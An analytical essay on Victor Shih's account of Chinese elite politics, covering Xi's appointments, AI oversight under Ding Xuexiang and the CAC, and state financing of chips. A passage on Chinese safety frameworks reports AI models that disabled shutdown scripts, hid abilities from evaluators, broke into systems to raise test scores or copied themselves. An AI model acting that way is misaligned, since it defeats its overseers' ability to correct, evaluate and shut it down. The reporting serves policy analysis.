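# Victor Shih on Chinese elite politics and the US–China AI race

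## Victor Shih and his theory of how Chinese leaders stay in power

Victor Shih is a political economist at the University of California San Diego who studies how Chinese leaders hold on to power and how the Chinese state moves money. He grew up in Hong Kong, moved to the United States at twelve and took a doctorate in government at Harvard. In *Victor Shih on 'coalitions of the weak' and how China is ruled*, he told Marquis that his adviser there was Roderick MacFarquhar, a scholar of the Cultural Revolution who insisted on getting the details of elite politics right. Shih has also been a principal at the Carlyle Group, an investment firm, where he analysed China's banks and property sector. He was the first to estimate the debt of China's local governments, according to UC San Diego's *Victor Shih Appointed as New Director*. His first book, *Factions and Finance in China* (2008), connected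 banking policy to rivalries among senior officials. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington describes it as the first book to explore that link.

Much of his later work uses a biographical database of the Chinese elite that covers 1921 to the present. He directed UC San Diego's 21st Century China Center from 2023 until July 2026, when Margaret Roberts succeeded him, and has since taken charge of the university's master's programme in Chinese economic and political affairs. In May 2025 he applied his work to artificial intelligence in a long interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Xi Jinping's paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*. His answers draw on a theory he had developed mostly from the politics of the 1960s and 1970s.

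### The people at the top

The Chinese Communist Party concentrates decision-making in the Politburo, and above all in its Standing Committee. The Politburo has 24 members and the Standing Committee has seven (CSIS, 2023). In the interview, Shih and Patel both say the Politburo has 25 members, which was the size of earlier Politburos (China Leadership Monitor).

Formally, the Central Committee, which has about 200 full members, elects these leaders by secret ballot. Susan Shirk, who founded the China center at San Diego, describes how this works in practice in a chapter of *The Party Remakes China* (2022), by Shih, Shirk and colleagues. A small group draws up a list with exactly as many names as there are seats. In 2007 and 2012 the Party also held non-binding straw polls beforehand, and many people believe Xi Jinping owes his job to winning the 2007 poll. Once in power he scrapped the polls,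 and before the 2017 congress he personally interviewed 57 senior officials instead.

Xi is a princeling, the child of a high-ranking Party official. According to Brookings, his father, Xi Zhongxun, was a Politburo member and vice premier. Shih told Patel that princelings gain from their upbringing as well as their name, because their parents can teach them how Party politics works. Other officials have to show that they have a talent for it, and nobody can tell in advance which of them do.

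### The argument of *Coalitions of the Weak*

Dictators can't govern alone, so they have to give power to others. In *Coalitions of the Weak*, Shih (2022) asks whom dictators can safely give it to.

A dictator in a one-party state cannot easily tell who has how much support, because everyone professes to be on the same side and there are no contested elections. Only an open conflict reveals this, Shih explained in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Victor C. Shih* (2022), and by then it is too late for the dictator to do anything about it. Power can also shift without anyone fully noticing, for instance after a famine. Shih (2022), in *Conclusion and the Future of the Chinese Communist Party*, treats such shifts as a basic source of instability. An official one layer below the top who has poor odds of an ordinary promotion may gamble on a coup, and because the leader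 knows this, he has a reason to strike first.

The obvious remedy is to promote people who have been loyal in the past, which Shih calls the factional strategy. Its flaw is that a loyal lieutenant with a large following of his own could still take over, and may later want to.

So the dictator can appoint people who could not replace him. Some are junior officials with few connections. Others are senior figures with a serious offence on their record, which he can use to ruin them. Shih calls a ruling group of such people a "coalition of the weak".

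This only works if the lower ranks obey whoever holds the office. In an example Shih gave Marquis, a novice in a high post orders a division from one place to another, and the division moves. The leader of a young regime with weak institutions cannot rely on such obedience and needs lieutenants who bring their own followers.

### Mao's last decade

In the 1950s Mao Zedong ruled with strong colleagues. They had run guerrilla bases during the wars of the 1930s and 1940s, and they brought their followers into government. Mao managed them by playing them off against each other.

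During the Great Leap Forward of 1958 to 1962, the state confiscated grain to pay for rapid industrialisation. In *Coalition of the Strong*, Shih (2022) cites estimates of sixteen to thirty million unnatural deaths. Mao's standing in the Party collapsed. He had packed the upper ranks with men who had taken his side in earlier struggles, many of them from his own First Front Army. In *"Counterrevolutionary Splittists" in Mao's Ruling Coalition*, Shih (2022) recounts how some of these men combined to sideline him. This is Shih's best evidence against the factional strategy, because few leaders have had lieutenants with longer records of loyalty.

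Shih does not claim that Mao had a plan when he launched the Cultural Revolution in 1966. At first Mao replaced purged veterans with other veterans. One of the replacements, Tao Zhu, kept protecting and promoting his own people even when Mao plainly wanted them gone, so Mao purged him too. Mao settled on a different sort of official only after two or three years of this.

Shih came across one such group by accident while collecting biographies. As he recalled in UC San Diego's *Coalitions of the Weak*, he noticed generals who had kept their posts through a campaign against counter-revolutionaries even though their own files labelled them "counter-revolutionary splittists". They were veterans of the Fourth Front Army, which had defied the Party leadership during the Long March, the Communists' retreat of the mid-1930s, by marching south into Sichuan when the main column went north. The Party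 was close to extinction at the time, and the offence remained a mark against these men for life. They knew how to run an army, and Mao could have any of them denounced as a traitor.

The other group was the "scribblers", young propaganda writers. One of them, Zhang Chunqiao, rose from a vice-provincial post to the Standing Committee in seven years. When his daughter asked in 1973 whether he felt triumphant, he replied, "Which army did I lead? Which battle did I win?" Shih (2022), in *The Scribblers Mafia*, reads this as a sign that Zhang understood how little power his title gave him. Mao also discarded scribblers freely because there were always more of them.

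The fall of Lin Biao brought the two groups fully to power. By 1969 Lin was Mao's chosen successor and had considerable control over the military. At a Party conference in Lushan the following year, he let his allies push doctrinal revisions that Mao had not approved. Mao then wanted Lin to prove his loyalty by purging Wu Faxian, the head of the air force and one of Lin's close followers. If Lin agreed, he would reassure Mao, but he would shrink the power base he needed as heir and show his remaining followers that their loyalty would not protect them. If he refused, he would look like a rival. Lin chose to protect his faction, and in September 1971 he fled and died in a plane crash. In *Realizing the Coalition of the Weak*, Shih (2022) argues that Mao could put Lin in this position because he had Fourth Front Army veterans ready to replace Lin's men, as they did afterwards.

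Historians disagree about Lin. Chinese officials maintain that he plotted to assassinate Mao, while the scholar Frederick Teiwes thinks he was trying to avoid trouble and fell victim to the ageing Mao's paranoia. Shih is closer to the official version, relying on memoirs that Lin's sympathisers wrote after prison, when they had little left to hide. As he describes them, those memoirs show Lin encouraging a line that Mao disliked, which is far less than plotting to kill him. But Shih's theory doesn't depend on a plot, because the demand to purge Wu would have trapped Lin almost as well if he were innocent.

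For the next five years nobody could challenge Mao, even as his health and mind failed. The arrangement ended within weeks of his death in 1976, when his colleagues arrested the Gang of Four, the radical group that included Zhang and Mao's wife, Jiang Qing.

Deng Xiaoping then brought back many of the veterans Mao had purged, and each repeated Mao's strategy on a smaller scale in his own domain. They favoured obedient technocrats with thin networks as successors, including Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao. Shih (2022) explains in *Weak Successors* that most of the veterans resisted promoting princelings, partly because of what the princelings had done as Red Guards and partly because they feared well-connected meddlers. Many princelings went into business and others joined the army. Shih told Kuo in *China's Political 'Coalitions of the Weak'* that a few, including Xi, started again in junior provincial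 posts. By the time Xi took over the Party in 2012, he had few princeling competitors left and good friends among the officers, and the technocrats lacked the networks and the nerve to resist him. This explains the weak opposition well, but it does less to explain why Xi came out on top rather than Bo Xilai, another princeling with a similar career.

### How to measure a weak official

Samuel Popkin, a colleague at San Diego, once asked Shih how he knew that these people were weak. It is a fair challenge, since one can always call the loser of a power struggle weak afterwards. Shih responded by measuring degree centrality, which is the number of ties an official has divided by the number he could have. In a group of *n* officials, a person with *d* ties has a degree centrality of

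*C* = *d* / (*n* − 1)

In a hypothetical group of eleven officials, each person can have at most ten ties. A former provincial boss who has worked with seven of the others scores 0.7. A speechwriter who has worked with one scores 0.1 and is, on this measure, the safer appointment.

The result depends on what counts as a tie. In his chapter of *The Party Remakes China*, which uses a dataset of more than 5,000 officials, Shih counts someone as part of a leader's faction if the two worked together before that leader joined the Standing Committee. He also measures how much a faction overlaps with Xi's, assuming that anyone with ties to both men would side with Xi. If four of the provincial boss's seven old colleagues had also worked for the top leader, the boss could count on three of them at most.

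Former colleagues may detest each other, which the coding does not capture. Degree centrality also measures only one of the two kinds of weakness. A Fourth Front Army general who had built up comrades over forty years might score high and still be at Mao's mercy, so for men like him the argument rests on the historical documents.

### What it costs

Weak officials carry out the leader's orders whatever the consequences. They also avoid building up the agencies they run, because a capable ministry whose staff have their own ideas starts to look like a power base. Shih told Kuo that in Mao's last years institutional policymaking stopped altogether and Mao governed by spoken instructions. A leader with large ambitions abroad needs able officers and economic officials to carry them out, but they may become a threat if he gives them real power.

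Shih expected similar policy failures from the Standing Committee that took office in October 2022, although he did not regard it as a coalition of the weak. Its new members had risen by agreeing with Xi, and he thought they would accuse any doubter of "deviation". His example was Zero-Covid, the lockdown policy China was still enforcing that autumn. Uncorrected policy failures are therefore poor evidence of which strategy a leader is following.

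### Prestige and soldiers

David M. Lampton, reviewing *Coalitions of the Weak* in the *China Quarterly*, called it "a monumental book for specialists". Joseph Torigian published a rival account of elite politics in the same year. He studied the struggles that followed the deaths of Stalin and Mao, and concluded that the winners had personal prestige and could call on the army or the secret police, while formal rank and attractive policies counted for little. For example, troops of the Central Guard Unit arrested the Gang of Four even though they held high office.

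In a review of Torigian's *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion*, Shih accepted much of the argument but thought Torigian had gone too far in dismissing institutions. He argued that only a handful of people at the top ever competed for power, and that lower officials such as county chiefs never did. Even generals who commanded hundreds of thousands of troops never sought the top post, because the rule that the Party controls the gun was so deeply ingrained.

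Shih and Torigian disagree about a condition that Shih's theory needs. Shih holds that subordinates obey a weak official because of his office. Torigian thinks it more likely that people obeyed Zhang Chunqiao because Mao backed him, and Zhang's quick fall after Mao's death supports this view. The difference hardly matters to a dictator while he is alive, since he gets his way in either case, but it matters a great deal after he dies.

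### Does Xi fit?

In 2022 Shih's answer was that this had not happened yet. Xi was promoting people he trusted, some of whom had big networks. The table combines Shih's comments that December on Xi's six Standing Committee colleagues with his network data from July.

| Member | Tie to Xi | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Li Qiang | Former secretary | At least 40% shared with Xi |
| Cai Qi | Former secretary | At least 40% shared with Xi |
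| Ding Xuexiang | Former secretary | Small, close to half shared with Xi |
| Zhao Leji | Family ties | Little overlap with Xi's |
| Li Xi | Family ties | Larger than Xi's own, mostly independent |
| Wang Huning | Served Xi as a think-tanker | Tiny, wholly shared with Xi |

Only Wang Huning was clearly weak. In 2023 Shih added Ding, who also oversees technology policy, as a partial exception because he had never worked outside Shanghai and Beijing. Before the 2022 congress, Shih had said that the large, separate factions of Wang Yang, Hu Chunhua and Li Xi might preserve some debate at the top, but only Li Xi got a seat.

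Some commentators told Shih that these well-connected appointees proved him wrong. He replied that Xi was still playing a factional game, and that a weak coalition might start to appear at the 21st Party congress, due in 2027, or even at the 22nd. That prediction is hard to refute because it is tentative and covers two congresses. The trigger he described in 2022 is more useful. If Xi's followers began to fight among themselves, Xi might purge them and replace them with junior officials, much as Mao did after 1967, when veterans he had meant to keep turned on the radicals.

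In May 2025 Shih told Patel that Politburo members used to have some autonomy in their own fields, but that now anyone who is slow to carry out Xi's wishes risks a purge. Many of them have spent their careers in such separate bureaucracies that they barely trust one another. Shih thought this was "probably by design", since friends might join forces against Xi. Keeping officials isolated is not quite either of his two strategies, because an official can have a large following and still be harmless if he is afraid to approach a colleague.

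The purges have continued since. CSIS (2025) noted that removals in defence and foreign affairs had reached the top ranks and broken with precedent. In November 2026 the Party placed Chen Jining, the Party secretary of Shanghai, under formal investigation. He is the fourth Politburo member to face one since 2022, according to The Irish Times' *A bright star falls in China* (2026). David Cowhig (2026), who runs a translation blog on Chinese politics, says Xi's removals are a post-Mao record. Xi's long tenure inflates the total, but Cowhig finds the numbers high even for a single five-year term.

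Nobody outside the leadership knows why Chen fell. The Irish Times' *Anti-corruption purge of China's Communist Party is a campaign without end* (2026) reports that Xi justifies the wider campaign by saying the Party needs discipline to keep governing. Tatlow and Feng (2026), in *China's purgemeister Xi Jinping strikes again*, wonder whether he is removing possible challengers before the congress, but say they are guessing. Chen was once president of Tsinghua University, and Shih had found in 2022 that Xi's followers from Tsinghua shared far fewer ties with him than his old provincial staff did. If Xi is removing people whose networks he does not control, Chen is the kind of person he would pick. But one case is weak evidence, and a leader following the factional strategy would also remove an ally who had grown too ambitious. The replacements will be better evidence than the purges. If the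 people who rise in autumn 2027 are mostly juniors with thin networks, or seniors with something to hide, Shih's theory will fit Xi much better than it did in 2022.

The same congress will probably not settle who succeeds Xi. Tatlow and Feng expect him to take a fourth term, which would keep him in office until 2032, when he will be 79. Shih told Patel that there is no succession plan, and that naming an heir is the one method history has shown to fail. A leader could instead rely on someone everyone accepts as speaking for him but who could never take his place, as Mao did with Jiang Qing. Shih suggested that Xi might use his wife or his daughter, because the Party's sexism and their lack of official posts would keep either of them from the top job.

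He did not expect this to lead to a calm handover. In 1976 the Long March veterans had known each other for decades and settled matters among themselves with little bloodshed. No such generation exists now, and Shih expected the next transition to be "more ruthless, more brutal", with a risk of capital flight if Xi died suddenly. He thought one steadying influence was the Politburo members who rose through the arms industry, since they might back any leader who maintained the subsidies. Torigian's work would suggest looking instead at the commanders of the guard units in Beijing.

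## Who decides on AI in Beijing and why the Party wants a brake

Under Xi, the Party has moved most policymaking into leading small groups. These bodies, some now called commissions, bring together officials from several agencies under one senior leader to decide policy in a single field. The Asia Society, a New York institute, calls one of them, the Central Comprehensively Deepening Reforms Commission, arguably the most influential policymaking body in the country.

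Shih told Patel how these groups make decisions. Before the meeting, an aide gives Xi a briefing book with the topic and a list of options. Xi may ask others what they think, but he has to choose, and his choice more or less becomes law. He and his colleagues hold policy meetings on about 270 days a year.

The move matters because of rank. Standing Committee members are formally equals, so they used to debate, and Shih says they sometimes overturned the general secretary's position. In a leading small group that Xi chairs, perhaps one other person, usually the premier, has comparable standing. The rest are vice premiers, ministers and provincial governors, who will not argue with him. Shih added that Xi is now so powerful that the premier would not dare to either. If that is true, Xi's personal power may explain the lack of debate better than the change of venue does, since people would presumably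 keep quiet in the Standing Committee too.

Xi also sets policy through his closing remarks at the Politburo's study sessions, where an outside expert gives a lecture and the leaders ask questions. Shih has talked to some of the lecturers, who told him that the questions are unscripted. In spring 2025 the computer scientist Zheng Nanning lectured on AI and made recommendations, according to Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study*. The state news agency Xinhua then published a summary of Xi's remarks for the rest of the bureaucracy to follow.

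### When the experts lose

In Shih's account, the leaders listen to experts all the time and sometimes overrule them for political reasons, not out of ignorance. Interest groups close to the leadership know that experts have influence, so they put forward their own, and Xi ends up choosing between them on instinct.

Shih's example is the Covid vaccines. He told Patel that a paper he co-wrote shows that experts told the government American mRNA vaccines were better. The government believed them, he said, but allowed only Chinese vaccines on the mainland, and state propaganda began to denigrate the Western ones. He explained that the drug companies were state-owned enterprises that needed a national brand and cash for research in advanced biology, which is part of China's industrial plans.

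Much of this fits the public record. Fosun Pharma, a Chinese company, had agreed by spring 2020 to distribute and eventually manufacture the Pfizer-BioNTech mRNA vaccine. Two years later mainland regulators still had not cleared it, although Hong Kong and Macau had, and health experts blamed politics and national pride, the Taipei Times (2022) reported. Nicholas Thomas, a professor of health security in Hong Kong, told Fortune (2021) that domestic coverage favoured the older type of vaccine, made from killed virus, to promote Chinese products. The first mRNA vaccine China approved, in March 2023, came from a local drugmaker, according to TIME's *China Approves Its First mRNA COVID Vaccine* (2023).

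State ownership explains less than Shih suggested. Sinopharm belongs to the state, but Sinovac, the other big producer, is private, and Fosun, which would have made money from the BioNTech vaccine, is Chinese too. A preference for Chinese technology fits the facts better. The harm from overruling the experts is also harder to judge than it first looks. Fortune (2022) reported in March 2022 that three doses of Sinovac's vaccine protected well against death. Those results came long after the government had made its choice, so they can't have been the reason for it, but they do mean the choice did less harm, provided that people got their third dose.

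### Ding Xuexiang

Shih told Patel that Ding Xuexiang, the first-ranked vice premier, would be responsible for any large AI effort. Ding has a degree in mechanical engineering from the Northeast Heavy Machinery Institute, according to Asia Business Daily, and Shih says he specialised in metal forging. Ding worked for decades in Shanghai, where he was a senior secretary to three successive Party secretaries, including Xi, who held the post for one year.

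In 2013 Xi brought Ding Xuexiang to Beijing as second-in-command of his personal office, which controls what reaches Xi's desk. Ding ran the Party's General Office from 2017 until he became vice premier in March 2023, according to Wikipedia's *Ding Xuexiang*.

Shih doesn't know why Xi trusts Ding so much. He read all the open literature and asked people in Shanghai, but found no explanation. He thinks Ding probably passed Xi information about other leaders in the city, which was then a stronghold of Jiang Zemin, though he admits that lots of people do that for Xi. Ding's small network also makes him a safe choice. Shih ranked Ding in at least the top quarter of the Politburo as someone to run AI, because his years in Shanghai taught him how private companies and foreign trade work.

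### What Ding said at Davos

Shih's main evidence for Ding's views on AI is a remark Ding made at the World Economic Forum in January 2025. As Shih paraphrased it, China needs to invest in AI but can't go all out without knowing what the brakes are.

Shih attributed the remark about brakes to a speech, but it does not appear in Ding's prepared address, *Keeping to the Right Path of Multilateralism* (Ding, 2025). In that address, Ding treated AI as a source of growth and regretted the widening gap between rich and poor countries. According to *Chinese vice premier calls for responsible AI global governance* (Cao Desheng, 2025), he made the remark afterwards, in answer to Klaus Schwab, the forum's founder.

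According to the official English summary (Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai, 2025), Ding compared AI to a car on an expressway, whose driver won't feel safe pressing the accelerator unless he is sure the brake works. He said China already had robust regulatory systems and would not engage in "excessive international competition". He wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, as it has been for nuclear safety.

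Ding never said whom the brake was meant to stop. Shih told Patel that the Party is afraid someone outside it, or even inside it, will use AI to usurp its power. He may well be right, but Ding's words fit an ordinary concern about safety equally well. The comparison is also an argument for speed, since a driver who trusts his brakes can go faster.

### Who oversees AI now

Shih made a factual mistake about Ding that affects his argument. He said that since 2022 Ding had headed the office of the Party's cyberspace commission, which Xi chairs, and that AI would stay under that commission and therefore under Ding.

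Zhuang Rongwen has headed the office since 2018 (Cao Yin, *New head for cyberspace watchdog*, 2018). CSIS notes that the office and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, are two names for the same body. Zhuang was still in charge when the People's Daily (2025) interviewed him in December, and in June 2026, according to Trivium China's *CAC chief sharpens the focus on critical-infrastructure security* (2026).

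Ding heads the Central Science and Technology Commission, as Patel said in the interview. In *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology*, William Zheng read the appointment as a sign that Xi was delegating more power. Ding still held the post in January 2026, according to Xinhua's *Senior Chinese official urges steady, sustained sci-tech progress* (2026).

So Ding mostly oversees the building of AI, while the CAC does much of the policing. In May 2026 Ding toured data centres to push for more computing power, Trivium China reported. That month the CAC, together with the industry ministry and the state planning agency, issued China's first policy on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Ding also talks about safety. In October he discussed AI governance with foreign executives, including Tim Cook, according to Xinhua's *Chinese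 vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026). It is unclear whether Zhuang answers to Ding on AI.

Shih also expected no new top-level body for AI unless the state decided to give DeepSeek every available chip, plus land and electricity. The planners would then have to be involved, and that might justify a leading group for AGI, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. So far he seems to be right, since the main AI documents of 2025 and 2026 came from existing agencies. But the Party announced the science commission in March 2023 and didn't reveal that Ding ran it until 2024, so it could have created an AI group without announcing it.

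### The brakes, and Patel's doubts

Shih thinks the Party is relaxed about AI in factories but worries about AI in government and in services such as video, where it fears that a hostile actor will start something the Party cannot control and undermine its authority. He expected the Party to respond at the bottom of the system, by having people in every agency and company that uses AI who can slow or stop it.

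Shih was "all but certain" that DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable model had startled American competitors that January, already had someone who could "pull the plug", because every major Chinese internet company has a team that can do this. He imagined the team doing so if AI began producing material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, faster than censors could handle it.

Patel was not convinced, because Chinese companies had adopted DeepSeek's model as fast as they could after its success, with official encouragement, and Xi had met the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Greater capabilities seemed only to make the Party keener on AI. Patel also pointed out that China produced TikTok and RedNote despite censorship, and that AI might be easier to control than people because developers can train it not to say certain things. Shih replied that the Party wanted the technology and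 would help DeepSeek find chips, but would still want "a human being checking everything".

Evidence since then favours Shih on the security motive. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that hostile forces were using generative AI to spread political rumours. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported that he called this a "direct threat to China's political, institutional and ideological security" and asked for a platform to monitor AI risks. His article supports Shih's claim about enemies outside the Party. The claim about rivals inside it remains Shih's inference, since a minister would hardly publish an article about them.

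Content control also matters as much as Shih said. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found that control of politically sensitive content had been the main driver of China's binding AI rules.

But no workforce could check all the answers that Chinese users get from AI. Chen put the number of users at more than 500 million in June 2026. Regulators have turned to measures that software can apply, such as mandatory labels on AI-generated content. Training models to censor their answers, as Patel describes, is more practical than human review, though it sometimes fails. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, acknowledges this in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which lists models that fail to absorb their safety rules and attackers who trick models into producing illegal content. A reasonable guess is that China will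 end up using automatic filters, with people reviewing the difficult cases.

Shih's prediction about pulling the plug is harder to check. TC260's previous framework, from September 2025, proposed "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations, Sheehan and Singer report. Under the agent guidelines of May 2026, developers should get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour, and users should keep the final decision, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). These provisions resemble what Shih predicted, but they concern what systems and their users should be able to do, and do not confirm that a team at DeepSeek is ready to shut a model down.

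Such a team could do little anyway, because DeepSeek publishes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Someone at headquarters can shut down the company's own servers, but the copies will keep working. TC260 recognises that users can strip the safety mechanisms out of open models and that developers cannot repair every copy.

### Stopping rivals and stopping runaway AI

The brake Shih describes protects the Party from people who would use AI against it, while AI safety researchers worry about a system that stops obeying anyone. The same off switch might work against both dangers, and Sheehan and Singer observe that AI that escaped human control would also escape the Party's control. But either danger can arise without the other. A rival faction with a perfectly obedient model would threaten Xi. And a model could pass every political test, never mentioning Falun Gong, and still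 copy itself onto someone else's servers.

Chinese policy now addresses runaway AI explicitly. The first version of the framework, in September 2024, said that future AI might acquire resources, replicate itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence, The Straits Times reports. In Framework 3.0, of September 2026, TC260 writes that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement. It cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from evaluators and broke into outside systems to raise their test scores.

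In June 2026 Premier Li Qiang warned of "technological runaway", according to Xinhua's *(Summer Davos) China to continue to participate in global governance on AI* (2026). Xi said in July that AI should "always remain under human control". Ding told a forum in September that such control was vital, Sputnik (2026) reported, and he listed it separately from the need to prevent misuse, a distinction he had not made at Davos.

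Most of this is still guidance. Framework 3.0 is not mandatory, although regulators may use it as a benchmark, as the legal scholar Wen Yuheng wrote in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). Guidance in China can quickly lead to formal standards. Within four months of the first framework, TC260 had drafted a plan for the technical standards to implement it, and some of those standards are now in force. However, the ones in force cover content labelling, the area the Party already cared about most. A binding rule that made developers prove they could shut down a model that stopped following instructions would be much better evidence that the newer concern is shaping regulation in practice.

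Wanting a brake does not mean wanting to slow down. When Anthropic's chief executive proposed a worldwide slowdown in September 2026, an analyst at the research firm Omdia said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, according to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026).

### Did DeepSeek train its model to read policy documents?

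Shih, who uses AI for his research, told Patel that DeepSeek was the best at finding out what the Chinese government is doing. When he asked a simple question about AI policy, DeepSeek returned high-quality links to official documents and meetings, while Baidu's model returned material that looked more like social media. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, and government policy moves Chinese share prices. Shih concluded from this that part of what the developers "really trained the model for" was to detect important policy documents.

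The motive is plausible, but the evidence is thin, since it comes from one scholar's experience with the web interface. Patel suggested that DeepSeek might have more Chinese-language data. The results may also reflect which sites a search engine ranks highly more than how the model was trained, because links on a chatbot's website usually come from a search engine attached to the model. Someone could test this by downloading the model, running it without search, and comparing its knowledge of obscure policy documents with that of other Chinese models.

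### How much comes from the top

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, would disagree with much of this account. He told the Center for Humane Technology's podcast that the biggest American misconception is that Xi personally dictates China's AI policy. Most decisions involve details that senior leaders never see. In his view, the leaders are "the ultimate backstop" and can stop an idea if they know about it and dislike it.

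Sheehan traces the ideas in a regulation back to whoever first had them. His best example is China's rule on deepfakes. Tencent, which had invested heavily in products that use generative AI, disliked the word "deepfake" and published reports that promoted "deep synthesis" instead and emphasized the benefits. The term entered official discussions and became the title of the regulation. The safety frameworks also have many authors. The acknowledgments in the 2025 version list Alibaba and Huawei alongside research labs and universities.

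Sheehan has better evidence than Shih on the content of AI rules because he can cite documents. Their accounts are partly compatible, since Shih accepts that a lot of expertise reaches leaders from below and is mostly describing what happens once Xi has expressed a preference. Xi probably has no preference on most technical questions. But officials who know that Xi could purge them will try to guess what he wants before he says it, and this influence doesn't show up in the record of how a regulation was made. Tencent changed the state's term for deepfakes and affected how it wrote the rule, but didn't persuade it to leave deepfakes unregulated.

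### What a coalition of the weak would do with AI

Shih partly applied his theory to AI. He told Patel that it matters who ends up in charge, since Xi promotes some officials who are "not very good", perhaps because officials like that depend on him. His example was He Lifeng, the vice premier for finance, who had presided over an enormous property bubble in Tianjin and might share control of any national programme to build data centres.

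The rest is inference. A leader who feared powerful lieutenants would give AI to someone with few followers, as Ding is. He would also have one person promote AI and another restrain it, as Ding and Zhuang now do, though an ordinary division of labour between ministries would look the same. The arrangement may not last. The job brings Ding into contact with chip companies, laboratories and universities, and those contacts will become more useful as AI becomes more important. If Ding built a following, the theory implies that Xi would move him or split his job.

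Weak officials might also be bad at halting dangerous AI projects. A censor who lets a subversive video through can expect punishment, so he will block too much. But an official who suspects that a model is escaping control may well wait for instructions, because the signs will be ambiguous, Xi badly wants to beat the United States, and the official would have to tell him, without any allies, to halt a favourite project.

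Good independent testing would help such an official by providing evidence to cite. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China's system for evaluating the most advanced AI lagged behind America's. The field is young everywhere, so politics may not be the cause. But Shih's theory gives a reason to expect the gap to persist, since a weak official would avoid building a testing agency strong enough to overrule DeepSeek.

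## How the Chinese state pays for AI and chips

Shih expects the Party to spend heavily on AI while also looking for ways to stop it. In his account, much of the money comes from household savings. The state holds down the interest savers earn and decides where the resulting cheap credit goes, a practice economists call financial repression.

State funding for AI and chips starts with capital controls, which stop most people from investing abroad. Without them, Shih told Patel, a Chinese investor could put money into Silicon Valley. Instead, some investors back Chinese technology companies, and many people leave their money in the bank, where it earns about 1%. The state controls the banks, which lend to companies in industries the government favours and help finance local governments' seed funds for start-ups. Cities borrow to acquire land and build infrastructure for AI science parks. The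 central government also has investment funds, which a chip or AI start-up at Tsinghua University can approach as well as private investors.

The standard quota for moving money out of China has long been $50,000 a person each year, not the $20,000 that Shih cited. People are supposed to spend it on things like travel and tuition, not on foreign shares or property. Savers can also invest limited amounts abroad through approved institutions, whose quota regulators raised in June 2025, according to the IMF's *People's Republic of China 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026).

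### What savers give up

If households hold deposits *D* at an interest rate *r*, and would earn *m* without financial repression, they lose this much each year:

*T* = *D* × (*m* − *r*)

Chinese banks held 350.65 trillion yuan of deposits from households, companies and others in October 2026, according to the People's Bank of China's *2026年10月金融统计数据报告* (2026). If 100 trillion yuan of household deposits earned 1.8%, the yield on ten-year government bonds in 2025, instead of 1%, savers would receive another 800 billion yuan a year, or about $120 billion. The 8.47 trillion yuan that households added in the first ten months of 2026 would increase this transfer from savers by about 68 billion yuan a year.

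The loss depends heavily on *m*. Shih mentioned a deposit rate of 4% when he discussed ending financial repression, which would put the loss at 3 trillion yuan. That rate is probably too high, because prices in China did not rise in 2025 and demand was weak, so interest rates would probably be low even in a free market. The bond yield is too low, partly because savers cannot easily move their money out of China. The true figure is probably between the two, and I think it is nearer the lower one.

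Most of this money comes from the rich. Shih told Patel that the top 10% of households own most of the deposits, while the median household has little besides its home. He therefore thought better medical insurance would help ordinary people more than higher interest rates, because they could save less for illness. Savers can also look for better returns inside China. Qi (2026) reported in *Rising Non-Bank Deposits Offset Rare Two-Month Fall in Household Savings in China* that household deposits fell by 2.05 trillion yuan in April and May 2026, while those of non-bank financial firms grew.

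### Output before profit

Shih contrasts capitalism, where investors want profit, with socialism, where officials want output. He told Patel that a Chinese state bank would not lend to a company that plans to make ten very profitable robots. But it may lend to one that can make a great many, even if that company never earns much, as long as the government has called robotics strategic. Chinese companies also want profits, but the banks push them to produce more.

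Bankers cannot easily judge whether a chip design is any good, so they send loan applications to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, where a panel of experts decides whether the technology is real. The experts and officials are supposed to have no stake in the company, and if they approve, the bank lends. Bankers have little reason to be careful, because the money isn't theirs and the ministry has already approved the application.

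Patel objected that central planning is not supposed to work, yet China has many of the world's leading companies. Shih replied that people notice the successes, but there may be more than a dozen failures for each one. He added that many of the successes did not come from the state system. BYD and Xiaomi, for example, began with mainly private money. Patel added the battery maker CATL, the drone maker DJI and High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent. Shih agreed, and named Huawei as a success that did have a lot of state funding.

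The failure ratio is Shih's impression, and most private venture investments fail too, so the ratio alone would not show that the state is unusually wasteful. His stronger point is that the state loses far more money on its failures. The IMF gives him some support, as it found that state-led investment has brought technological advances but also low returns and excess supply.

Shih also said that dozens of people at the ministry went to jail for approving bogus chip projects and taking part of the money. Investigators did detain the head of the national chip fund and several of its managers in 2022, but they were fewer than Shih described, and most worked for the fund rather than the ministry.

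Arthur Kroeber, a founder of the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics, supports Shih on BYD. In *Why China's manufacturing economy is dominating*, an interview Patel did soon after the one with Shih, Kroeber called BYD "basically a private company", but he also cited estimates that the electric-vehicle industry and its suppliers received $200–300 billion in subsidies. Private investors may have started BYD, but it grew up in an industry the state subsidized. Shih gave no figures for Huawei. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) records that a government consortium bought Huawei's Honor business in 2020. The purchase helped Huawei, but it explains little about how the company paid for its earlier growth.

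Kroeber accepts that there is a lot of waste but minds it less. He compares China to a giant venture fund that is willing to lose money for years if a few bets pay off. In his view, this doesn't turn into ordinary central planning because companies have to compete for export markets, where they cannot buy off officials, and face brutal competition at home. He also told Patel that private companies learned to grow from their own profits because banks preferred to lend to state-owned ones. This fits Shih's list of private successes fairly well.

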